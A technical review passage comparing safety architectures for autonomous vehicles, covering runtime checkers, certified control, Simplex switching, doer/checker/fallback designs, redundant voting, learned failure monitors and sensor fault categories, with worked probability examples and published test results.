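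Safety standards normally prohibit a checker from relying on unverified learned outputs, so the paper sets a condition under which it may. The paper represents the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. The checker may use a learned output only if no path of arrows runs in either direction between the function that produces it and the function being checked. When the checker is checking obstacle detection, it can use lane detection because neither function depends on the other. It can't use the output of a preprocessing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault in that step could cause errors in both the detector and the checker.

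If only obstacle detection fails, the checker still protects the car. The difference appears when lane detection also fails. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault alone makes the car unsafe, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault alone does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault causes the checker to give a wrong result. The table gives the risk when both faults are present, with an invented example in the last column.

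| Arrangement | Risk when both fail | f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 92% |
| Checker without lane data | f₁ | 20% |
| Checker with lane data | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and exclude this case from the guarantee, since a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. But the older checker would still have braked for the obstacle, while the new one may wrongly place it in the next lane. The size of the added risk depends on how often the two functions fail together. The condition also allows them to share an earlier stage, and in the tested system both used the same camera and lidar data.

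The checker also sends information to the primary controller. When it rejects a command, it sends the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is unsafe too.

The main tests used TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, in the CARLA simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unchecked car hit it in all ten runs, and the checked cars never did. When it was in the next lane, no car hit it, but with an earlier checker that lacked lane data, the car finished the route in only one of ten runs. With lane data, the car finished in seven runs, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unchecked car.

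TransFuser++ cannot take the checker's constraints as input, so the researchers tested replanning with another planner in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. They did not test both directions of communication in one system. The guarantee also requires working sensors and obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

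### Evidence from the primary controller

In Chow and colleagues' certified control approach, the primary controller submits each proposed action with a certificate, a small set of sensor readings chosen to show that the action is safe. The checker tests only the certificate.

A lidar return is good evidence because the laser pulse travelled to a surface and back, so nothing blocked the line in between. To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller selects returns that cover its whole cross-section. The checker then makes three tests:

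- Every return must come from beyond the stopping distance.
- The returns must extend from one edge of the lane to the other, and over the full height the car needs.
- The gaps between neighbouring returns must not exceed a set size.

Any obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would block at least one of these lines. The return along that line would then come from too close, and the first test would fail.

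The controller can't invent readings, because each sensor signs its data with a cryptographic key that the controller does not have. It can leave readings out, and in snow it has to, because snowflakes also reflect the laser. But if it leaves out the readings from a real obstacle, the gap in the data fails the third test.

Signing and verifying 100 lidar points took only 1.4 milliseconds when the sensor and checker shared a secret. The lidar tests ran without signatures, but a camera version included them. The researchers tested that version against four kinds of malicious controller, which proposed wrong lane lines, altered the image or its timestamp, sent old images, or sent nothing. The checker detected all four. It accepted only images less than 0.8 seconds old and ordered a stop if no certificate arrived for that long.

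Chow and colleagues ran the lidar tests on a one-tenth-scale model racing car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the certificate. They then hung plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out the cables too. The checker found the gaps this left and rejected the certificate. The checker had 32 lines of code, which the researchers proved correct by hand, while the controller software needed to produce the certificate had 2,162.

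The guarantee covers only obstacles larger than the permitted gaps. In the one setting for which Chow and colleagues give figures, it ruled out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. At that distance it rules out a car but not a motorcycle, which is also the obstacle that a simple lidar checker misses in their argument against such checkers. A stricter setting would require more readings and would still not help with a thin horizontal object, such as the barrier arm of a car park, which can fall between two rows of the lidar scan.

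Each certificate also describes a single moment. A clear lane may not stay clear if a car is about to pull out of a side road, so a complete system would need a rule for moving traffic as well, such as RSS.

Lane lines are harder to certify because they are a convention with no fixed physical form. The certificate contains a camera image and the proposed lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then whether the image shows markings where they should be. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the checker caught several wrong lines. It also rejected certificates when paint had faded or other cars hid the markings. A check took 0.18 seconds, which is too slow for a car in traffic.

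Sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. Chow and colleagues therefore added lidar points along each line and required them to lie on the ground. On the model car, the checker rejected a line of tape on a raised platform that looked correct in the camera image. But the checker had to accept the ground level from the primary controller without evidence.

Certified control suits a controller that can output the reasons for its decisions. An end-to-end model does not normally do this, although engineers could write separate software to collect lidar readings along its proposed trajectory. A bug in that software could stop the car on an empty road. Bansal and colleagues criticize certified control for this, and Chow and colleagues accept that it is a problem when stopping is risky.

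### Two complete pictures of the scene

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that the usual design, which merges all the sensor data into one picture, works well as long as every sensor does. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the sensing subsystems are not independent.

Mobileye instead builds two complete pictures of the road, one from cameras and one from radar and lidar. *True Redundancy* distinguishes this from designs in which each sensor supplies only part of a single picture. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* explains that the company ran two separate fleets of development cars to make sure each subsystem could drive alone. In the finished car, the camera subsystem is the main one and the radar and lidar subsystem is the back-up.

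The reasoning goes back to the paper that introduced RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that testing a single perception system thoroughly enough would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They proposed three subsystems and a majority vote. If each misses a danger with probability p, the probability that the majority misses it is at most

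3cp²

where c allows for subsystems that fail together more often than chance would predict. Suppose each subsystem has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous miss in any given hour. If c is 1, the bound is about one miss in 3.3 billion hours. If c is 100, it is one in 33 million. Engineers can check a rate of 1 in 100,000 with far less driving than a rate of one in a billion.

Mobileye calculates the chance that two subsystems both miss a critical object by multiplying their separate chances of missing it. The company says that tens of thousands of hours of data are then enough to validate each subsystem, while a merged system would need hundreds of millions of hours after every software update. Multiplying is correct only if the subsystems fail independently, and fog or an unusual object might make both fail together. The calculation also assumes that the car reacts when either subsystem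 detects something, which means it will also react to every false detection from either one.

With two pictures of the road, a checker can test a trajectory planned from one against the other. Mobileye's *Driving AI* describes a later design in which a checker called the Guardian evaluates the primary controller's trajectory without planning a route of its own. Mobileye still uses independent sensing systems for its planned robotaxis, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

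Unlike the simple lidar detector, a full second perception system can identify and track moving road users. But it is far too large to verify in the same way as the 32-line checker, so confidence in it must come from test data and from evidence that the two systems make different mistakes. Mobileye also varies the methods within each subsystem. For example, the camera subsystem detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in one image and by triangulating between several cameras.

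### Watching the learned model

Another group of methods estimates how likely the primary controller is to be wrong, without checking what is on the road.

A checker can treat an unfamiliar scene as a sign of trouble. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress images and rebuild them. An autoencoder rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from its training data, so a large error suggests a scene that the controller has not learned to handle. The car then switches to a deterministic perception system. But unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. A bright pink lorry may be new to the system and easy to avoid, while a pedestrian in dark clothes on an ordinary street may not register as unusual.

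A second sign is uncertainty about what to do. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) built a model that generates 128 candidate trajectories from the same sensor data. A wide spread among the candidates suggests high uncertainty. A simple safety rule based on these candidates raised the driving score in simulation by only 1.7%.

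A monitor can also try to predict failure directly. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained one network to predict a vehicle's next camera images and another to judge whether the predicted scenes were safe. They then calibrated the predicted chance of staying safe, so that about 90% of the cases given a 90% chance should stay safe. Prediction errors accumulate over time, and the predicted images gradually stop resembling those the second network was trained on, so they adapt that network during operation. They tested the method on simulated tasks and small camera-driven racing cars.

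Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether looking for warning signs inside the model helps detect failures, using an end-to-end planner called VAD and recorded city drives. They counted a plan as a failure if it differed from the human driver's path by more than 2 metres on average over three seconds, or if it led to a collision that the human driver avoided. By this measure, VAD failed in 31% of 5,119 frames. They repeated the test with five other definitions of failure, including coming within 1 metre of a road user and touching the road boundary.

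Each score below is the chance that a monitor assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| What the monitor used | Large deviation or collision | Within 1 metre of a road user | Contact with the road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of camera features | 0.500 | – | – |
| Planner's internal data | 0.844 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
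| Car's motion, driving command and planned trajectory | 0.900 | 0.703 | 0.818 |

Unfamiliarity was not a useful signal here. A monitor trained on the planner's internal data did well, but one that used only information available from outside the planner did as well or better. Adding the internal data to the outside information brought no clear improvement. This is encouraging for checkers that must work alongside an end-to-end model without access to its internal data.

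The scores are still far too low for a safety check. When the outside monitor rejected the riskiest fifth of the frames, VAD still failed in 17% of the rest. High scores can also be misleading. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a heading more than 10 degrees off, a monitor given only the driving command, such as an instruction to turn, scored 0.795. It had mostly learned that such errors are more common in turns. On sharply curved paths, every monitor did little better than chance. Most of these failures were also only departures from what a human did, and no car drove the planned trajectories.

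Monitors like these can justify slowing down or looking more closely, but a low risk score is not evidence that the road is clear.

### Can the checker be learned too?

Most of the monitors in the last group are learned, which raises the question of whether a checker should be. A learned checker would interpret the scene better. A paper bag and a rock can leave the same gap in a lidar certificate, and the geometric detector can't tell them apart either, but a learned checker could. It might also recognise that a police officer is waving traffic through a red light, which no distance formula covers.

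*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds an AI system around a driving model to improve the scene information given to a verifier and revise recovery manoeuvres using the verifier's feedback. The robotaxi company Waymo also uses an AI-based layer to validate its driving model's output.

Engineers can't verify a learned checker, for the same reasons they can't verify the primary controller. Chow and colleagues argue that an unverifiable checker adds little confidence beyond what any second implementation would add, and they think people overrate the value of a second implementation. A learned checker also needs maintenance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, notes that a change in conditions may require retraining the detector as well as the controller, and revising the safety argument.

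A checker that catches nine out of ten dangerous trajectories would still prevent many accidents, even without a proof of correctness. But it is hard to show that it catches nine out of ten of the trajectories that this particular controller gets wrong. Those are rare, so there is little data for training or testing, and a checker trained on the same drives as the controller may miss the same things.

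The risk also depends on what the learned part is allowed to do. If a simple verified checker and a learned one can each reject a trajectory, a mistake by the learned checker can cause a false alarm but can't overrule the simple checker's rejection. The verified protection therefore remains as long as the fallback is safe. In Synergistic Simplex, learned lane lines can make the system release the throttle instead of performing emergency braking, so a mistake can remove protection. Certified control also lets unverified software discard sensor readings, but the test for gaps limits what the software can discard.

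## What happens when the two systems disagree?

When the checker rejects a trajectory, a car moving at 20 m/s travels another 2 metres in the tenth of a second before the next decision, so engineers have to decide in advance what will control it. The fallback could be a simple verified program, a second full driving system or a stored manoeuvre that stops the car. The choice determines how early the checker has to act and whether the journey can continue.

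### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

Simplex has three parts: an unverified controller that drives well, a verified one that drives more simply, and switching logic. The unverified controller drives for as long as the verified one could still rescue the car. The logic therefore lets a command through only if

x(t + Δ) ∈ R

where x is the state of the car and its surroundings, Δ is the time until a later switch could take effect, and R is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the car safe.

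When the fallback must take over depends on what it can do, however capable the primary controller is. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary lorry, and its fallback can only brake in a straight line at 8 m/s². The car needs 25 metres to stop. If the switching logic runs every 0.1 seconds and a switch takes another 0.3 seconds, the car can travel 8 metres before braking starts, so the switch must begin at least 33 metres from the lorry. At 30 metres, the primary controller may still have room to change lanes, but if the lane change goes wrong, the fallback can no longer prevent a crash. A fallback that brakes at only 4 m/s² has to take over at 58 metres, so it interrupts the primary controller more often.

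Engineers who use Simplex work out R at the design stage, but on a road R changes whenever another car brakes or pulls out. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues describe the original approach as a closed-world assumption and relax it in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2018). They pair the main driving channel with a simpler supervisor, which has some sensors of its own and monitors two kinds of condition while the car drives. Internal conditions cover the main channel's error reports and whether the car is following the planned trajectory. External conditions cover the traffic and require the estimated risk over the next few seconds to stay below a limit. Neither set of conditions can be complete, but one may reveal a hazard that the other misses.

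In this design, the cause of the danger determines which system drives next. If another driver cuts in, the main channel is still healthy and has the better picture of the scene, so it carries out the safety manoeuvre itself. The supervisor takes over if the main channel fails to do so or shows an internal error. The supervisor plans continuously so that it is ready to take over. It can also send the main channel a regular signal. If the signal stops, the main channel ends the trip because the car no longer has a supervisor.

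Törngren and colleagues present this in a position paper, without tests, and mention many long discussions about which channel should do what. They leave open whether the supervisor could hand control back. They also note that stopping can be dangerous, for instance in a tunnel or in the fast lane of a motorway. A fallback for such places has to change lanes and find somewhere to stop. This requires good perception, which makes it hard to keep the fallback simple enough to verify.

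### Checking the fallback too

Doer/checker/fallback designs, in which the doer is the primary controller, deal with this by treating the fallback as another system that might be wrong. The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed a version that *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, from the car-industry supplier TTTech Auto, divides into four subsystems for driving, monitoring, fallback and decision. TTTech Auto notes that a car has an advantage because it is already on the ground and can quickly reach a safe place such as an emergency lane.

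Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, call this version channel-wise and describe how it works:

- The primary controller and the fallback both plan all the time. The fallback plans only minimal-risk manoeuvres.
- Each sends its trajectory and commands to the checker and to two identical, simple decision units.
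- The checker tests both trajectories against its own picture of the scene.
- The decision units pass on the primary controller's commands unless the checker has rejected them. In that case they pass on the fallback's commands, if the checker has accepted those.

The decision units also send the checker a copy of what they received. A faulty computer could send a safe trajectory to the checker and a different one to the decision units, and the copy reveals the mismatch.

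If the checker rejects both trajectories or stops responding, the car carries out a stop stored in advance. This is the last resort because the car can no longer adapt the manoeuvre to what happens on the road. If only the fallback fails, the primary controller brings the car to a stop. A single failure in any of the three complex subsystems therefore ends the trip.

In the layer-wise version, the primary controller and the fallback each have their own checker. If the fallback or its checker fails, the primary controller can continue the journey under its own checker. This design requires a fourth complex subsystem, and after such a failure the car's only backup for the rest of the journey is the stored stop.

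AD-EYE, a design from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, sets limits on how the primary controller may drive instead of judging each trajectory. A supervisor with simplified perception monitors the surroundings and the vehicle's state, and continually updates these limits. In fog, for example, they might cap the speed at 15 m/s. If the primary controller exceeds the limits, a separate fallback takes over and follows paths that engineers have validated in advance. The supervisor will raise false alarms if the limits are too tight and miss hazards if they are too loose. AD-EYE does not check the fallback, so the car will follow an unsafe trajectory if the fallback plans one.

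The Autonomous, an industry group that TTTech Auto founded in 2019, compared published designs on six qualities, including availability, simplicity and cybersecurity. The group judged designs that combine a doer, a checker and a fallback most suitable, according to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024). It named independence between the subsystems as a key challenge. The comparison was qualitative, and the group did not measure how much safer any design would be.

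### Letting three systems vote

Triple redundancy runs three complete driving channels at the same time, and voters pass on the majority output, so no channel has to take over from another. Because driving systems of different design rarely produce identical outputs, the version that Drago and colleagues analyse uses inexact voting, which counts two outputs as agreeing if they are similar enough.

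| Outputs from the three channels | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At least two are similar | follows the similar outputs |
| All three differ | carries out the stored stop |
| Two differ and one channel is silent | carries out the stored stop |
| One output and two channels are silent | follows the only output |

In the last row, the car keeps going, but on a single channel that nothing checks. As a result, the car oddly stops when two working channels disagree but carries on when one of them has broken down completely.

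Setting the threshold for when two trajectories count as similar raises the same problem as comparing two planners when one passes a box on the left and the other on the right. A tight threshold makes the car stop needlessly because good controllers fail to agree, but a loose one can let a dangerous trajectory count as similar to a safe one.

Voting works better on a yes-or-no question. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives the example of a car with a camera, a radar and a lidar that is following another car. Each sensor's data is used separately to decide whether to brake hard. Suppose that each decision is wrong with probability ε, whether or not braking is necessary, and that the errors are independent. The table compares three rules for ε = 0.001.

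| The car brakes if | Needless braking | Missed braking |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor asks | 1 − (1 − ε)³, about 3 in 1,000 | ε³, 1 in a billion |
| at least two ask | 3ε² − 2ε³, about 3 in a million | 3ε² − 2ε³, about 3 in a million |
| all three ask | ε³, 1 in a billion | 1 − (1 − ε)³, about 3 in 1,000 |

A car with three sensors that brakes whenever any one of them signals a hazard almost never misses a hazard, but it brakes needlessly about three times as often as a car with one sensor. If it brakes only when all three signal a hazard, it almost never brakes needlessly but misses hazards more often than a car with one sensor. Braking when at least two of the three signal a hazard makes both errors rare.

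Many driving questions have more than two possible answers, so a vote may not produce a majority. Three systems estimating where the lane is, for example, may give three different positions. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a rule called Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF), which doesn't require any two estimates to match. The primary system estimates the lane's position, and the guardian checks whether that estimate is valid. If it is, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the fallback system's estimate.

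Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each system fails independently with a probability of at most ε, PGF fails with a probability of the order of ε². The exact figure is easy to work out when each probability equals ε. The combination gives a wrong answer in three cases:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it: ε × ε = ε²
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too: ε × (1 − ε) × ε = ε² − ε³
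- The primary is right, the guardian rejects it anyway, and the fallback is wrong: (1 − ε) × ε × ε = ε² − ε³

These add up to

3ε² − 2ε³

which is the same as for a two-out-of-three majority. With ε = 0.001, the combination fails about 3 times in a million, while one system alone fails 1,000 times in a million.

On a yes-or-no question, the primary-guardian-fallback rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye explains this with the camera as primary, the radar as guardian and the lidar as fallback. If the camera and radar agree, they are already a majority. If they disagree, the lidar's answer must match one of theirs, so following the lidar also means following the majority.

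The calculation assumes that the fallback is as good as the primary. A cruder fallback makes the last two cases more likely, and in the last case the car would have been fine without a checker. The calculation also depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If a single cause made the primary and the guardian fail together once in 10,000 decisions, this alone would produce over 30 times as many failures as the formula predicts.

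Engineers could avoid choosing a rule for resolving disagreements by feeding all the sensor data into one network and letting training determine how to combine them. Mobileye's Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue against this with a constructed example in which two signals are easy to interpret and a third, representing the camera, is hard. If each signal gets its own network and the networks vote, the error rate falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all three quickly learns to use the easy signals, but its error rate then stays at ε for a long time. With ε = 0.001, this lasts about 1,000 times as long as it takes to learn the hard signal alone. The example shows that this can happen in training, but not how often it happens with real sensor data. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument because it builds separate subsystems.

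### Choosing among several drivers

In most of these designs, a rejection ends the trip. A car with several full driving channels can switch to another and continue. In *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), each channel has its own perception and planner, and an arbiter tests every channel's trajectory against every channel's perception of the scene. The arbiter can therefore use any channel's perception to find a danger in another channel's plan.

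For each trajectory, the arbiter adds up the risks at every moment in the next few seconds, multiplying the probability of each harmful event by its severity. From this it works out the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can wait before an emergency manoeuvre has to begin. It then applies three rules:

- Use the most preferred channel that is safe, but wait at least 2 seconds between switches made only for preference.
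- If the current channel is heading for danger, switch to a safe alternative once the remaining time has fallen to a value set for that alternative.
- If 0.4 seconds or less remain and there is no safe alternative, start the emergency manoeuvre.

The value in the middle rule prevents a switch from coming too early or too late. An early switch gives the current channel no chance to correct itself, and a late one forces the new channel to brake hard. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest setting it from the car's speed v, the braking a that passengers should feel after the switch, and the emergency braking a_e:

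τ = (v/2)(1/a − 1/a_e)

At 20 m/s, a channel that should brake at no more than 3.5 m/s² has to take over about 1.6 seconds before emergency braking at 8 m/s² would begin. If it may brake at 4.5 m/s², 1 second is enough.

In one simulation, a pedestrian was about to cross the road. Channel 1 placed the pedestrian well away from the road and planned to drive on. Channel 2 placed the pedestrian close to the road, and in its model of the scene, channel 1's trajectory ended in a collision. The last safe intervention time was 1.6 seconds, above channel 2's value of 1.5, so the arbiter left channel 1 in control. A tenth of a second later, channel 1 had not changed its plan and the remaining time had fallen to 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter switched to channel 2, which continued the journey safely.

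Hanselaar and colleagues inserted failures into chosen channels to compare the Safety Shell with three other designs at speeds from 8 to 25 m/s. In the simplest, a checker with its own perception stops the car after a rejection. In the merged-perception design, the planner avoids obstacles that either of two perception systems reports. In the third, any of three perception systems can restrict the car's commands under the RSS rules.

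| Inserted failure | Measure | Checker and stop | Merged perception | Three perceptions with RSS | Safety Shell, two channels | Safety Shell, three channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 misses an object | reached destination | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Channel 1 plans a dangerous trajectory | reached destination | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Channel 2 detects a pedestrian in the lane who isn't there | reached destination | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
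| Channels 1 and 2 miss the same object | collided | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

None of these designs had a collision when only channel 1 failed, but they differed in whether the car could carry on. With the RSS design, the car got stuck behind a pedestrian in its lane because it had no second planner to find a way round. It also braked at 8 m/s² for a falsely detected pedestrian, as expected under the any-sensor rule. The two-channel Safety Shell's peak braking averaged only 0.2 m/s², because the channel that detected the false pedestrian could plan a path around it.

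The last row shows that switching between planners doesn't help if every channel has missed the same object. The third channel prevented the collisions, even though the researchers had limited it to 50 km/h.

The test conditions were favourable because, apart from the inserted failures, every channel correctly predicted the movements of all the objects it detected for up to 3 seconds. The researchers also chose which failures to insert, so the percentages measure how each design responds to those failures but not how often a real car would meet them. Hanselaar and colleagues warn that in a crowded street, the channels might classify all of one another's trajectories as dangerous and leave the car unable to move.

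Fu and colleagues proposed Daruma, a general pattern for this kind of cross-checking, in the same paper as their study of disengagements. With three channels, it tests three trajectories against three pictures of the scene, which makes nine combinations. Each channel then receives a safety score, which the arbiter weighs along with comfort and efficiency.

Fu and colleagues give an example in which voting on the plans would be worse than cross-checking them. Two of three channels detect a child crossing the road, but only one of them plans to stop. The other plans to drive on, as does the channel that missed the child, so a majority vote would choose driving on. Cross-checking finds the danger because driving on leads to a collision in two of the three channels' views of the road. Channels can also report the reasons for their plans. If one reports that it is stopping for a red light, the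 arbiter can lower the scores of channels that plan to drive through it.

One study tested whether different driving systems fail at different times by running three of them through the same simulated traffic while a script steered the car. Baidu's Apollo missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto missed 4 and openpilot missed 17. Apollo was the most capable overall, but it detected one fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto detected the same cyclist earlier. A weaker system can therefore be right when a stronger one is wrong, at least in this small set of simulated scenes.

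Fu and colleagues did not test Daruma itself. Daruma's hardest task is deciding which channel to rely on. If one channel reports an obstacle and another reports a clear road, either the first has detected a false obstacle or the second has missed a real one, and the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Why the design that drives longest is not the safest

Drago and colleagues compared four of these designs in a mathematical model of a motorway pilot, a system that drives on motorways without human supervision. The four were channel-wise doer/checker/fallback, layer-wise doer/checker/fallback, AD-EYE and triple redundancy. In the model, every component works at the start and fails at random. Nobody repairs failed components, so each car eventually either stops safely or ends in an unsafe state.

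In the model, each complex component, such as a driving channel or a checker, fails once in 100,000 hours on average, and each voter or selector once in a million. In the main comparison, shared causes account for one-eighth of the complex components' failure rate. Of the complex components that fail, 30% produce wrong outputs and the rest stop producing output. The stored stop succeeds 85% of the time. For triple redundancy, the model also includes disagreements between healthy channels, at a rate of once in 10,000, 100,000 or a million hours.

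| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Continuity of service | Eventual safe stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | highest | behind voting with rare or medium disagreement | about the same as voting with rare disagreement |
| Channel-wise | second by the end | second lowest | second highest |
| AD-EYE | below channel-wise | between layer-wise and channel-wise | highest |
| Voting, rare disagreement | overtaken by channel-wise | among the two highest | low |
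| Voting, medium disagreement | second lowest | among the two highest | low |
| Voting, frequent disagreement | lowest | lowest | highest of the voting designs |

Voting with rare disagreement tolerates failures, so it keeps the car driving for a very long time, but each failure leaves the car with less protection. Eventually, two faulty channels may agree on an unsafe command, or the only remaining channel may be faulty. The channel-wise design stops after the first failure, so it spends little time with reduced protection, and its safety declines more slowly.

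Stopping often is also unsafe, because the stored stop can fail. If healthy channels disagree once in 10,000 hours, these disagreements alone would stop about 97% of the cars within 35,000 hours. If 15% of those stops fail, about one car in seven would end up in an unsafe state. This explains why voting with frequent disagreement ranks last for safety.

The layer-wise design has the best safety record up to 35,000 hours but a poor one for eventual safe stopping. Cars that are still driving count as safe in the first record, and many layer-wise cars are still driving. The record for eventual safe stopping depends only on how each car's service ends, and cars that keep driving after a failure are more likely to end unsafely.

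In the model, a car with a failed fallback keeps driving for thousands of hours, whereas in practice it would go to a workshop after the trip. The model therefore probably makes the designs that tolerate failures look more dangerous than they would be with regular repairs.

When Drago and colleagues assumed that more of the failed components produced wrong outputs rather than none, the layer-wise and voting designs ended in an unsafe state more often, while the results for AD-EYE and the channel-wise design barely changed. The latter two designs depended most on the stored stop, whose success rate the researchers varied from 75% to 95%. AD-EYE ranked first for eventually stopping safely, but that ranking depends on a manoeuvre that the model represents with a single estimated success rate.

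The other numbers are also estimates, partly agreed with The Autonomous, and no field data support them. The model assumes constant failure rates, so it ignores aging. It also assigns all complex components the same rate, so AD-EYE gains nothing in the model from having a simpler checker. Every stop carried out by a working fallback is counted as safe. Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, which presents Kopetz's design on its website, although that design did not come first on any measure.

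A larger problem is that a component in the model stays broken once it fails. This is much more realistic for a dead processor than for a detector that misses one pedestrian and works normally a second later. The rankings are therefore more informative about broken components than about functional insufficiencies, which were the more common cause of disengagements in California.

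## Which failures does each channel catch?

A second channel can be a copy of the first, a separately written program, another set of sensors, a set of rules or a monitor. Each misses some kinds of failure. The table below compares five options, taking each on its own:

- A duplicate computer runs a copy of the primary controller's software on the same sensor data.
- Diverse software is a separately written driving program that uses the same sensor data.
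- Independent sensors supply a second picture of the scene to compare with the primary controller's.
- A rule-based trajectory check applies rules such as a safe following distance, but relies on the primary controller's picture of the scene.
- A monitor of unfamiliar inputs flags scenes unlike those in the training data.

Each channel has its own computer. A channel catches a failure if it detects it early enough for a fallback to prevent harm. The entries are based on what each channel receives and computes, not on measured rates.

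| Failure | Duplicate computer | Diverse software | Independent sensors | Rule-based trajectory check | Monitor of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing fault | yes | yes | sometimes | sometimes | no |
| Software defect | no | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | no |
| Sensor blinded, miscalibrated or late | no | no | yes | no | sometimes |
| Object missed or misclassified | no | sometimes | sometimes | no | sometimes |
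| Wrong prediction of another road user | no | sometimes | no | yes, within its assumptions | no |
| Unsafe plan from correct perception | no | sometimes | no | yes | no |
| Safe but unlawful act | no | sometimes | no | only if it includes the law | no |
| Wrong destination or forbidden area | no | sometimes | no | only if it knows the mission | no |
| Failed actuator | no | no | no | no | no |

The duplicate computer catches only the first failure, so it does little about functional insufficiencies.

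### Computers and software

One flipped bit can turn a speed target of 12 metres per second into 28. A duplicate computer still calculates 12, and the mismatch exposes the fault. A trajectory check would also reject 28 metres per second on a city street, unless the fault has disabled the check too.

Which failures a check catches depends on where it runs. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) catalogues common safety arrangements and the faults each one covers. A checker on the same processor core as the program it guards does not cover random hardware faults, because one fault can stop both. It still covers some software mistakes, because it uses a different algorithm. Separate cores may not be enough to cover hardware faults either, because cores on one card share a power supply and a clock. Several of the arrangements therefore require separate cards.

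A watchdog that only checks for a regular signal from the computer is unreliable, because a timer can keep sending that signal after much of the driving software has crashed.

Software defects affect every copy. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reports that some cars that had stopped for a school bus were wrongly classified as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all with the defect. A duplicate computer running the same release would have made the same mistake.

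A separately written program might not have made the same mistake, but two teams can misread a requirement in the same way. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's catalogue does not cover design errors that recur in every version, even when those versions run on different processors.

### Sensors that look healthy

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar into five categories by cause. Its definition of "fault" includes fog and other conditions in which the sensor itself works as built.

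| Category | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | an ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range | health indicators for each sensor |
| Environmental | mud covers a lens | health indicators for each sensor |
| Calibration | vibration gradually turns a camera on its mounting | comparison between sensors |
| Software inside the sensor | frames arrive late, out of order or not at all | checks on timestamps and frame order |
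| Synergistic (several causes together) | moisture enters a cracked lens and condenses | detectors built for single faults may miss it |

A blinded camera is fairly easy to notice because the image is dark or blurred. A miscalibrated camera is harder to notice because it still delivers sharp images at the normal rate. If it has turned by 2 degrees, a car 50 metres ahead appears about 1.7 metres to one side, roughly half the width of a lane, and nothing in the image shows the error. Software that merges sensor data often gives less weight to a poor signal, but Possenti and colleagues point out that this does not remove such an offset. Gradual drift is especially hard to notice because the system keeps working while its sensors' readings slowly diverge.

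A late image can look as good as a current one because it correctly shows where everything was a moment ago. If an oncoming car is closing at 30 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds makes it appear 9 metres farther away than it is. Possenti and colleagues class timing errors as software faults because they usually arise when the sensor's own software processes or timestamps the data. A timestamp check catches a late frame if its timestamp is correct. If the timestamp is wrong and makes the frame look new, only a comparison with another sensor or with the car's own motion can expose the delay.

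Independent sensors therefore help only if the checker compares their data before merging it. Possenti and colleagues released 94 routines that imitate these faults in recorded data, and developers could use them to test such comparisons. They did not calibrate the severity levels against damaged sensors, so the taxonomy lists possible faults without showing how often they occur.

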